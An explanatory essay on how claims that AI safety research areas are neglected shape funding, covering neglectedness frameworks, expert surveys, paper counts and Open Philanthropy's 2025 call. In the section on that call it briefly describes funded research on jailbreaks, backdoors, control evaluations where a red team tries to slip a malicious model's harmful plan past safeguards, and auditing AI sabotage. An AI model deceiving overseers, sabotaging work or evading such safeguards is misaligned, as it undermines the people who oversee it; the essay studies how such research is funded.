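# How claims that AI safety research is neglected shape funding, and how funding changes the claims

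## What does it mean to call a research area neglected?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm as they grow more capable. It includes experiments on trained models, mathematical theory, and the study of rules for AI companies. Researchers, advisers and funders often make claims of neglect, which are public statements that some part of this work gets less money or effort than it should.

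Claims of neglect deserve study because money follows some of them, and the money then alters the facts on which the next claim rests. The process is a loop with four steps:

1. Someone whom funders listen to publishes a claim of neglect.
2. A funder writes the area into a call for proposals, a public invitation to apply for grants on listed topics.
3. Money moves to the area, and some researchers move with it.
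4. Grant lists, staff counts and publication counts change, and the new data support the next claim or undercut it.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since that November), the field's largest philanthropic funder, issued a call for research that included neglected areas of technical AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a similar call named the Alignment Project. Such calls have already contributed to a new claim of neglect. Michael Dickens, who surveyed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, passed over technical research partly because recent calls, including some from these two bodies, already covered its neglected areas. He focused instead on policy advocacy, which his report argues is neglected.

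### Why small areas attract funders

Many grantmakers in this field judge neglect as one of three criteria, alongside importance and tractability. Coefficient Giving devised the scheme, and a quantitative version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written by an organisation that advises people on their careers. Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on how little anyone spends on the problem now. As ratios, they multiply:

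(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The right-hand side is the marginal return, the good done by the next unit of money or effort, which is what a funder wants to know. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes the three criteria as proxies that Open Philanthropy's staff use when a direct estimate of this return would be too difficult or error-prone.

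A small area looks attractive because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar does less good. Suppose that a one per cent rise in an area's spending does the same amount of good at any level of spending. If V is the area's value (importance times tractability) and x is its current spending, one more dollar is a proportional increase of 1/x, so the marginal return is V/x. Total good then grows with the logarithm of spending, and every doubling of spending adds the same amount.

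Suppose two equally valuable areas receive 20 and 80 million dollars a year, and the marginal return in each is inversely proportional to its funding. The next dollar then does four times as much good in the smaller area. If a funder raises that area to 40 million, the next dollar does only twice as much good there, and at 80 million the advantage is gone. New funding can therefore make a correct claim of neglect wrong within two grant rounds.

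Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called logarithmic returns a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one. His supporting evidence includes Nicholas Rescher's observation that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources behind them grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern.

Cotton-Barratt also gave a theoretical reason to expect logarithmic returns. Suppose a field's problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and a problem's difficulty is unrelated to the value of solving it. Researchers solve the easy problems first. Each further order of magnitude in difficulty then takes about ten times as much effort as the one before and yields about the same benefit. He tested this on a model field of 100 problems, each five per cent harder than the last, with researchers working on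 all of them at once. If returns were logarithmic, the marginal return after 1,000 units of effort should be a fifth of what it was after 200. In the model it was about a quarter, which is close enough for most purposes.

The logarithmic approximation is weakest at the beginning and end of a field, and many parts of AI safety are near the beginning. Cotton-Barratt cites one empirical paper, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in young ones. The paper counted first-rate contributors, which is an uncertain measure of progress. On a square-root curve, the marginal return in the area with 20 is twice that in the area with 80, rather than four times. According to the essay *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy's staff treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 they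 modelled the returns of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a curve on which the marginal return falls more slowly, in proportion to spending to the power −0.375. On that curve, the ratio between the two areas is about 1.7.

The same spending gap can justify a strong or a mild preference for the smaller area, and a funder can't tell which from the spending figures alone. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of 80,000 Hours, makes this complaint and adds that even a shallow look at an area is better evidence than its size. That seems right for a funder who already has proposals to review. Size is most useful earlier, when funders are deciding which areas to look at.

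### When an area is small for a reason

80,000 Hours says neglect is a good sign only if other people are neglecting the problem for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, which plays some part in almost two thirds of the world's ill health but has only a handful of institutes working on its causes. There are so few partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Someone who looks only at spending could mistake that judgement for an oversight.

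In the ageing case, direct spending also understates the effort, because much biomedical research bears on ageing without carrying the label. Oehlsen admits that "relevant" spending is hard to define crisply, and Open Philanthropy's staff usually leave out private investment and basic research when they add it up. How broadly a problem is defined also affects how pressing it looks. Malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it was singled out as a promising part of it, and 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Redefining a problem can also be honest, since a well-funded problem may contain an approach that hardly anyone has tried, a point made in the title of *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*.

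Sometimes an area is short of grantmaking staff rather than money. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking names staff time as the main obstacle to doing more, and says that promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), colleagues recruiting for the same teams say that when they hire one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

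A commenter who had made grants for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why money was idle when he could name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some groups want donors other than Coefficient, that some of their possible uses of money fall below its standard, and that others are in a queue that nobody has time to work through. Much of the disagreement comes from people having different kinds of grant in mind. Giving more money to a known organisation takes little staff time, but finding a founder for a new one takes a lot. An area with no organisations will look extremely neglected on a spending chart, but it is also where extra money is most likely to sit unspent until someone can use it.

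Returns may also rise before they fall. If a line of research needs five people and a large computing budget before it can produce anything, funding one person's salary achieves almost nothing. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira studied the general problem in collective action, meaning efforts whose benefits people share whether or not they contributed. They found that when each contribution raises the value of the next, a core group most likely has to make the early contributions before others join. A small contribution to an area below its minimum size can therefore be wasted even when a large one would be well worth making.

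80,000 Hours says returns to research might increase at very small scales but doubts it, because the first work in an untouched area also shows whether the area is any good. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports, based on a decade of grants, that the first dollars spent in a truly neglected field can have an especially large effect. This is a funder's judgment of its own record, and it concerns whole causes such as housing reform more than narrow research topics. Coefficient Giving also says there that it now gives importance more weight than it once did and will enter a crowded field if the problem is large enough.

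### A count, a comparison and a request

People who call an area neglected may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another within a paragraph.

Anyone can check the claim that a research area is small by counting the grants or staff on a list, provided that everyone agrees on which work belongs to the area.

No count can show that an area is smaller than it should be, because that claim compares marginal returns. In the earlier example of areas with 20 and 80, if the larger area is now four times as valuable, the marginal returns are equal and a funder gains nothing by moving money between them. The smaller area's fifth of the budget is then the right share. Showing that an area is short of money requires arguments about value and about the projects that extra money would buy.

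A specialist who says "my area needs money" is making a request, which may be justified. The specialists who know best which projects are going unfunded are often also the people who gain most if a funder agrees. A funder can deal with this by asking which projects need money and judging those projects.

The everyday meaning of "neglected" adds to the confusion. As *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* points out, most people take the word to mean that nobody else is working on the problem, while effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, use it for the good that one more worker would do. Readers can therefore mistake a count of the people working on a problem for a comparison of how much good one more worker would do there and elsewhere.

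Writing on AI safety has long moved directly from describing an area as neglected to recommending more work on it. In Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an article from about 2017, Seb Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism observes that strategy, outreach and policy work had not kept up with the field's overall growth, and he recommends more of it. His recommendation assumes that these kinds of work should grow in step with the rest. That may well have been true, but a chart of spending cannot show it.

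### Correction, herding and fads

When a claim of neglect shifts funding, the result could be good or bad, and the area's growth alone is not enough to tell which. Three terms help distinguish the possibilities.

In a correction, money moves to an area with a higher marginal return, and the flow slows as that return falls. The benchmark is the rule Oehlsen describes, under which funders shift money until the last dollar does equal good everywhere. Nobody can observe a marginal return directly, but a funder can look at the weakest grants it approved. In a correction, the weakest grants in the new area are clearly better at first than the weakest grants elsewhere. The gap closes as the area grows, and the funder then stops expanding it. Overshoot occurs when money keeps flowing after the area's marginal return has dropped below that of the alternatives.

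The global campaign against lead poisoning shows how a cause begins to become less neglected. Philanthropies were spending about $10–15 million a year on it when Coefficient Giving launched a dedicated fund in 2024. The fund paid out $42 million in its first year, more than tripling annual spending. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar spent on lead now does less than a third of the good it did before. That may still be better than the alternatives, but the case for funding lead work can no longer rest on the old spending figure.

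Herding means that funders follow other people's choices instead of their own evidence. The sign of herding is that a funder enters an area after a rival's announcement even though its own reviewers have learned nothing new about the work. Timing alone is weak evidence, because two funders who read the same good paper will also enter the area at about the same time. Funders can also have sound reasons to follow others. Coefficient Giving says that its long commitments signal seriousness to other funders, and where an area must reach a minimum size, a second funder's money is worth more once the first has paid to start the work.

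A fad is a rise and fall in support for a research area that evidence about the area's value does not explain. A drop in funding after a string of failed experiments is not a fad, and neither is funding that levels off because the best projects already have backers.

More than one of these descriptions can apply to the same funding. Herding concerns how funders decide, a fad is a pattern in spending over time, and a correction depends on whether the money ended up where it did more good. Funders who copy one another can still end up funding an area that already deserved the money.

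### Who pays

Philanthropies, governments and companies all pay for AI safety research, but the amounts vary widely and some are less visible than others. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by the small grantmaking platform Manifund, uses a broader count and lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. The other funders with a 2025 figure in the bulletin total somewhat under $160 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the money. Manifund warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice. Even so, a single funding call from a funder of that size can change the data behind later claims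 that an area is neglected.

Governments contribute less through the programmes that Manifund lists. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each. The British Alignment Project has over £27 million, which comes from the government, philanthropies and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

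Companies also support outside researchers. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. But much of what companies spend goes to their own staff, and Manifund's list of grants has no figure for that spending. A survey based on grants can therefore make an area look almost empty even when company teams are working on it.

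## Who says that parts of AI safety are neglected, and on what evidence?

Most published claims of neglect come from researchers at think tanks, nonprofits and security companies who hope funders will act on them. Funders make such claims too, such as the UK's Alignment Project, which has called some of its research areas underrated. People making these claims usually poll experts or count papers, though a few rely mainly on argument. Some don't check how much effort an area already receives.

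### A survey of 53 experts

In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a ranking of technical research on AI safety and security. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Most of those invited had written papers that the team used as examples of each area. Fifty-three replied, about one in ten.

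Respondents picked the broad categories they knew best. For each area inside those categories, they said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Solving the area's core problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of economic damage. The answer is the importance score.
- An additional $10 million or so over the next two years would produce significant, measurable progress. The answer is the tractability score.

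The team averaged the answers and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These six areas came top:

| Area | Importance | Raters | Tractability | Raters | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 3 | 4.25 | 4 | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 3 | 4.33 | 3 | 20.22 |
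| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4 | 4.25 | 4 | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 9 | 4.22 | 9 | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4 | 4.25 | 4 | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 16 | 4.25 | 16 | 18.59 |

Most of these rankings depend on scores from three or four people. If one of the three people who scored the importance of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests had given a score one point lower, that area would have dropped from second to fifth. The score for the sixth-ranked area is much more reliable than the score for the first, because 16 people rated it and largely agreed.

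O'Brien and colleagues also left 29 areas out of their ranking because fewer than three people had rated them on one or both questions. These included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Few ratings don't mean that an area lacks promise. Two areas in the published top 15 miss the team's own cut-off, an average of at least 4 on both scores. One of them, work on how language models reason and where their reasoning fails, scored only 3.5 for tractability. The team calls the results directional.

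The choice of $10 million also affects the scores. Access control, which limits who can reach a model's weights and how, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it and similar security work need larger programmes lasting several years. An area like this can be badly short of money and still score poorly if $10 million is too little to get the work started.

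### From a high score to a shortage of money

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon, are "undercapitalized" relative to their importance. IAPS's *Expert Survey*, a web summary, uses the same word. But the survey had no question about how much money or how many people an area already had.

The inference has a reasonable defence. The survey's tractability question asked about a fixed sum rather than a proportional increase in resources, and ten million dollars would make far more difference to a tiny area than to a huge one. A respondent who knew an area's budget would therefore have allowed for it when answering, and the promise score would be a rough estimate of the marginal return. An area with an unusually high marginal return is, by definition, short of money.

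But the answers are too coarse to support that reading. Someone who strongly agrees that $10 million would bring significant progress may expect anything from a little progress to a revolution. The wording also favours evaluations, because a new test is a measurable result that a team can deliver within two years, while a theory may take ten. Respondents also received no funding figures, so anyone who misjudged an area's budget would have misjudged what another $10 million could add.

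The team's more direct evidence comes from written comments, in which five of the 31 respondents who favoured these kinds of work said that a lack of funding for top talent was the main bottleneck. The same passage lists groups that already run such tests, including the leading AI companies, the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes in the United States and Britain. O'Brien and colleagues also report that Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for tests of how well AI agents handle realistic tasks. The area therefore had several backers, though this doesn't show that it had enough money.

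Elsewhere, the survey report makes a better argument, that companies may underinvest in finding their models' hidden abilities. Regulation may depend on what the models can do, so companies may have a reason to understate it. That would be a bad reason for an area to be small. The argument applies most clearly to independent testing, and much less to tests that companies want for their own purposes.

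A later count suggests that "evaluations" is too broad a heading. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a catalogue of the field, lists 34 papers on testing capabilities in general and 13 on autonomy, but only six on weapons of mass destruction. A funder could fairly conclude that far less work is done on weapons than on general capabilities, though the weapons count may be too low because researchers have good reasons not to publish the details of biological weapons tests. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* also says that the catalogue's compilers are specialists in almost none of these topics and spent only about two hours on each entry.

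### Did respondents favour their own fields?

Respondents to the survey may have favored their own work. O'Brien and colleagues recruited people who had written papers in each area and told them to rate the topics they knew. They hoped that this would spread any bias evenly, so that it would not affect the ranking, but they could not check because the answers were anonymous.

Even if the bias did spread evenly, it would still inflate overall enthusiasm. One headline result is that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This is less impressive because we would expect that answer from people who have chosen to spend their careers on the subject.

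The results contain some evidence against simple self-promotion. Three people who had chosen the category on the general theory of deep learning gave its areas importance scores between 2 and 2.67. Ten people gave the use of AI feedback in training an average tractability score of 2.8. So some experts will give low scores to work close to their own. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody can tell from them whether the evaluation researchers scored their own work as harshly.

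### The survey and the 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's call for funding opened on 6 February 2025, while the survey was still collecting answers (21 December 2024 to 4 March 2025), and closed before the ranking appeared in May. The survey's findings therefore could not have prompted the call. O'Brien and colleagues cite the call, with its $40 million and 21 research areas, as an example of existing funding for work on hidden abilities.

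The call may have influenced the survey a little. On 22 February, 16 days after the call opened, the team invited 45 more experts in categories that had drawn few answers, and some of them could have read the call before they replied. The funder and the respondents may also have reached similar views because they had read the same papers. Any resemblance between the ranking and the call is therefore poor evidence that a claim of neglect influenced funding.

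### A security agenda and its conflicts of interest

In July 2026 a group drawn mainly from the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND published *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which ranks possible projects and takes existing effort into account. The group first interviewed five of the 30 senior experts it had invited and drew up a list of 60 projects. Fourteen people then met in a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas and rated each project's importance.

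Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take. Last, two researchers searched public sources for existing work on every project, leaving out student projects and anything else too small to make substantial progress. The team combined the results as follows:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The extra 1 stands for the new project. The formula assumes that every project working on a problem contributes equally, so a project that joins one existing effort gets half the credit, and a project that joins two gets a third. The formula has the same form as the one for logarithmic returns, with a count of projects in place of dollars.

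Unlike the O'Brien survey, this method lowers an area's score when work on it already exists. But it counts a three-person nonprofit the same as a national programme, and it misses confidential work in companies and governments. The scores are also sensitive to small decisions. If the researchers found no existing effort on a project and later noticed one, its score would halve.

The importance ratings are also sensitive to one person's score. The team converted the five-point scale to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in its scoring guide, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. If all 14 participants rated a project, one person's change from 4 to 5 would raise its average by more than six points. The project rated most important, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI, is less than six points ahead of the fifth.

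A high cost-effectiveness score can mean that a project is cheap rather than badly neglected. The top project, a public hub for security guidance and training materials, scores 2.29 on cost-effectiveness but only 8.75 on importance. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model's weights while the model runs, scores 42.73 on importance but 0.02 on cost-effectiveness. O'Brien's respondents had also rated it very important and hard to advance with $10 million.

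Several of the paper's authors could profit if people followed their advice. Two of them co-founded and hold shares in Irregular, which sells security assessments, audits and red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to the paper's disclosure, the recommendations on red-teaming, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents and, according to the disclosure, could benefit from the paper's advice on agents.

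The main safeguard was RAND's peer review. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, had to disclose any ties that might bias them, and read the authors' full disclosure before they began. RAND asked them whether the method could have biased the results in favour of the authors with conflicts of interest, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The disclosure lists RAND's questions but not the reviewers' answers.

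The published scores allow a partial check. Auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications, both close to Irregular's business, rank second and third for cost-effectiveness. Auditing would have made the final list without the cost-effectiveness calculation, because the workshop also ranked it eighth for importance. Red-teaming specifications would not have made it, since their importance score is 18, roughly half that of the project ranked tenth for importance. Their cost-effectiveness rank therefore depends on the effort estimates and on how much existing work the researchers counted. Participants also disagreed more about their importance than about that of the average project. This doesn't show that anyone distorted the results, but a funder would be wise to get a second opinion on red-teaming before paying for it.

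The agenda and the survey are not fully independent of each other either. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded, co-wrote the agenda and gave feedback on the survey. In a field this small, agreement between two lists may be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

### Counting papers

Counting papers avoids asking people to judge their own fields. For the IAPS report *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by topic. Thirty-one concerned better ways of using human feedback in training, and another 19 mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings.

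Some topics had almost nothing:

- Safety by design, which seeks kinds of AI that are safer from the start, had two papers.
- Model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave, had one.
- Multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting, had none.
- Control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that works against its developer, had none.

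Because companies keep some work private, Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They concluded that the first three topics on this list might progress slowly without outside support. This analysis of incentives is the most useful part of their work, because it offers a reason why companies might neglect valuable research. They caution against using the paper alone to choose what to fund, since it does not assess how promising each approach is.

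The count has been both corrected and disputed. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a web summary, gives a total of 61 papers, from before the team corrected an error in its code. After the correction, Zach Stein-Perlman shared the study on a forum in *IAPS* (2024). In the comments, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy said the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's output in his field. Delaney replied that neither of the team's searches, one for keywords in titles and the other on company websites, had found most of the papers Conmy listed. He declined to add them because that would treat the companies inconsistently. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thought counting papers was a poor strategy in the first place.

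The zero for multi-agent safety shows how much a search rule can affect a count. Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had built a set of tests for cooperation between agents. The count excluded its papers for reasons such as a first author from another institution or a title without the right keywords. Delaney and colleagues say that the zero understates the companies' work.

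Safety by design is an example of a topic that is rare in company papers but well funded elsewhere. ARIA, a British government agency, had already put £59 million into one version of it, which aims at mathematical guarantees of safety. Delaney and colleagues mention this in a footnote and predict that the approach will get plenty of attention whatever companies do.

Going by O'Brien's later survey, multi-agent safety has the best case for neglect of the three topics that Delaney and colleagues picked out, and safety by design has the weakest. Every multi-agent area in the survey ranked in the top 30, so the low count and the high ratings agree at least to some extent, though only about seven people rated most of those areas. Model organisms also did fairly well, ranking 22nd with 14 raters. The nearest equivalent to safety by design ranked 45th, and experts disagreed about it more than about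 any other area.

### Later counts

More recent counts are much larger, but they measure different things. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and finds 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and uses a language model to judge from each title alone whether the work concerns safety. A topic may look small in one of these counts and substantial in another even if the amount of work on it hasn't changed.

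Growth in the field also makes a topic's share of papers a misleading measure of neglect. According to *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that addiction to AI and the loss of human skills are overlooked risks, leading AI conferences accepted about 600 safety papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025. A topic with a steady 60 papers a year would have fallen from 10% of the total to about 3%. Its supporters could call it increasingly neglected even though the number of papers on it had not changed.

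Researchers still use this kind of evidence for new claims. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines 69,290 conference papers, partly to find out how often safety research deals with race. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) compares work on attacking AI systems with work on defending them, using the papers cited in 37 reviews of the field. The paper notes that the balance it finds may reflect what the reviewers chose to cite rather than what researchers produced.

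Delaney and colleagues also had to choose their categories, which they built from several published agendas, including one that Open Philanthropy issued in 2022. So a funder's list can help define the gaps that researchers later report to funders.

### Michael Dickens's case for policy advocacy

Dickens says he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into research and how much into policy or advocacy, though his sense is that research gets far more money. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, cites "quick estimates" that work on putting safety ideas into practice gets less than 10% of what research gets. For policy work, Dickens relies on Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that governance researchers outnumber governance advocates by three to one.

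The number of advocates is probably small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of 489 full-time staff at 45 organisations that do non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. If Green-Lowe's ratio of three researchers to one advocate held across the whole group, about 120 would be advocates. But three researchers per advocate could still be the right number, or even too few, if one advocate can use the findings of several researchers.

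So the case depends on Dickens's reasoning. He says research reduces risk only if governments and companies act on it, and that researchers already know enough to start drafting rules. He also thinks very powerful AI may arrive within a decade, which would leave too little time for a long programme of policy research. Funders can assess these claims without knowing how much anyone spends on advocacy. Dickens admits that some of his recommendations make sense only to people who share his assumptions, and that he has no background in policy.

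Dickens also needs to show that advocacy works. His best example is SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that passed the state legislature in 2024 before the governor vetoed it. He takes how close the bill came to becoming law as a sign that success is achievable.

The most serious objection is that advocacy could backfire, for instance by turning politicians against regulation. Dickens reviewed research on protests and found that peaceful ones tend to increase public support. He infers that milder forms of advocacy are unlikely to do harm, but says he has no direct evidence for this. He also says that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, though he doesn't understand why. If they are right, the field is small for a good reason, and hiring more advocates would make things worse.

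## How did Open Philanthropy choose what to fund in its 2025 call?

Dickens left technical research aside partly because he thought recent calls already covered its neglected areas. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas that its staff thought offered "high leverage" for understanding and controlling AI. They did not claim that these areas were neglected, and the word "neglected" does not appear on the call's main page. They warned that the selection leaned towards areas their grant evaluators knew, and that it was not meant to rank the most important topics. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the proposals were good enough.

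### The terms of the call

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. Staff then asked promising applicants for a research plan, timeline and budget. For a small grant, these and a short video call would usually be enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for computing and access to AI models, a project of six months to two years, a new academic lab, or a research organisation. New organisations faced a higher bar than other applicants.

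Applications closed on 15 April 2025. The form stayed open until 15 July for applicants whom staff had asked to revise and resubmit. Anyone else who applied in those three months also had to meet a high standard.

Staff sorted the areas into five groups. They put a star on eight favourites and a dagger on three areas where they would be hard to convince, which left ten unmarked:

| Group | What it covers | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
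|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | One team builds safeguards and another tries to break them | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Deception, hidden reasoning, tricking human raters | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | Predicting or steering a model through its inner workings | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | Principled ways to predict how a model will behave | 2 | 1 | 0 |
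| Alternative approaches | Conceptual work on future risks; new ideas for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Some topics missing from the list were covered elsewhere, so their absence is not evidence of the staff's priorities. Tests of dangerous capabilities, which O'Brien's respondents rated highly, had a separate call, and so did AI governance. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the first version of the page, also pointed applicants to other funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute.

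### How the list steers applicants

Open Philanthropy advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid those marked with a dagger and, ideally, pick one marked with a star. Staff expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas but would give priority to work inside them.

The eligibility rules could steer researchers more than the stars did, because they affected how someone would design a study. Open Philanthropy (2025) explained in a separate guide what a proposal in each area had to include, what would strengthen it, and which projects staff would like to see.

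Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules. In much jailbreak research, an attack succeeds if the model answers a question it should have refused. Open Philanthropy had a stricter requirement. Projects had to study models that competently pursue a forbidden goal, not ones that merely hallucinate or make a mistake. Staff also preferred work on AI agents and on cases where nobody had asked the model to misbehave. A researcher planning an ordinary jailbreak study would have had to redesign it, or at least describe it differently, to have a good chance of funding.

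Other areas had rules of the same sort:

- Control evaluations needed realistic tasks that gave a malicious model a chance to do harm, a blue team that designed safeguards, and a red team that tried to get a harmful plan past them.
- Work on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, had to assume an attacker with full access to the model's weights. Studies of weaker attackers, such as someone who could only tamper with the human ratings used in training, would get low priority or fall outside the call.
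- Alternatives to adversarial training, the practice of training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, had to make a single model safer. A proposal to surround the model with monitors belonged under control evaluations.
- Methods for unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a model, had to survive an attacker with the weights. In the test that staff recommended, a red team gets the weights and some of the deleted facts and tries to recover the rest.

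The unlearning rule excludes a lot. For example, a method that trained a model to refuse every question about virology would fail if a red team could bring the knowledge back by retraining the model on a few of the missing facts.

The example projects gave newcomers something close to a finished idea. One was to test whether slightly changing an earlier experiment would still show that adversarial training fails to remove backdoors and sometimes makes them worse. Another was to measure how well human auditors catch sabotage by an AI system. The guide may also have influenced people who never applied. A commenter on a 2025 post by an Open Philanthropy grantmaker uses the call to help people who want to enter the field think about which experiments to run or learn to run.

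### Did neglect guide the choice?

Open Philanthropy uses neglect as one of its criteria for choosing whole causes, as its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. It had judged that AI safety met this criterion about a decade earlier. But neither Berger's account nor the call describes anyone applying the criterion again to each of the 21 areas. Staff said only that they drew up the list in consultation with unnamed technical advisers.

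"High leverage" might imply neglect if it means a high marginal return. It could equally mean that a result in one area would help researchers in many others, which doesn't depend on how many people already work in that area.

In one area on the list, staff asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders because sparse autoencoders were already the most widely studied tool for finding what a network represents. That is an argument from neglect, though the area has no star. Similarly, the rule on jailbreaks excludes blunders partly because staff expected companies to fix them anyway while making their models more capable.

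Neglect doesn't easily explain other choices. Backdoors got a star even though Open Philanthropy described a lively contest between researchers building them and researchers removing them, and said it wanted to fund the next round. New "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence got a dagger. Almost nobody works on an entirely new research agenda, so ranking areas by neglect alone would have put moonshots near the top.

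Half of the call's stated motivation concerns superintelligence, and staff wrote that existing approaches might all fail to align it, so the dagger on moonshots doesn't mean they thought the problem unimportant either. The call gives no reason for the daggers. Perhaps staff doubted that most proposals would work, or that they could tell good ones from bad ones. Either would be a reasonable ground for a high bar. A funder could have produced this list by weighing importance, neglect and tractability together, or while giving neglect hardly any thought.

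The documents more clearly support another influence, which is what the evaluators happened to know. Open Philanthropy acknowledges this bias in the call, and the backgrounds of two grantmakers are consistent with it. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, describes Max Nadeau as a former researcher in robustness and interpretability, and Jake Mendel as a former research scientist at Apollo Research who mentors in interpretability. Twelve of the 21 areas are in the adversarial and transparency groups, which are closest to those subjects. This evidence is only suggestive, because both were large subjects across the field and a team with other backgrounds might have included them too.

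In a comment on Mendel (2025), *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, another grantmaker on the team wrote that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory. The commenter thought the team was probably neglecting other areas of similar size because nobody on it knew them well enough. In the same discussion, an outside critic wrote that most of the team's grantmakers didn't have the technical understanding to judge work on what he saw as the hard parts of alignment, and he blamed this for the lack of grants for such work.

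So the 2025 list partly reflected its evaluators' expertise. A dagger discourages applications, which leads to fewer grants, and an area with few grants looks neglected to anyone who later counts them. The count would be accurate, but anyone using it to argue for more money would need to know whether the largest funder had looked at the area and discouraged applications, or had no one able to evaluate the proposals.

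A month after the call opened, Berger wrote that it outlined the research directions "we see as most promising", a description that leaves out the call's caveats. His description is consistent with the call's warning, since staff may see most promise in the subjects they know. But a reader who saw only Berger's sentence would take the list for a considered ranking of the field.

### Why the funder had spent so little

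Open Philanthropy had been spending far less on technical safety than its staff thought it should. In *New roles on my team* (2023), the then head of the programme put its grants at about $25 million in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023, and thought the team could easily at least double them if it had more staff. Berger put the 2024 figure at roughly $50 million, called that rate of spending too slow and said the organisation was "playing catchup".

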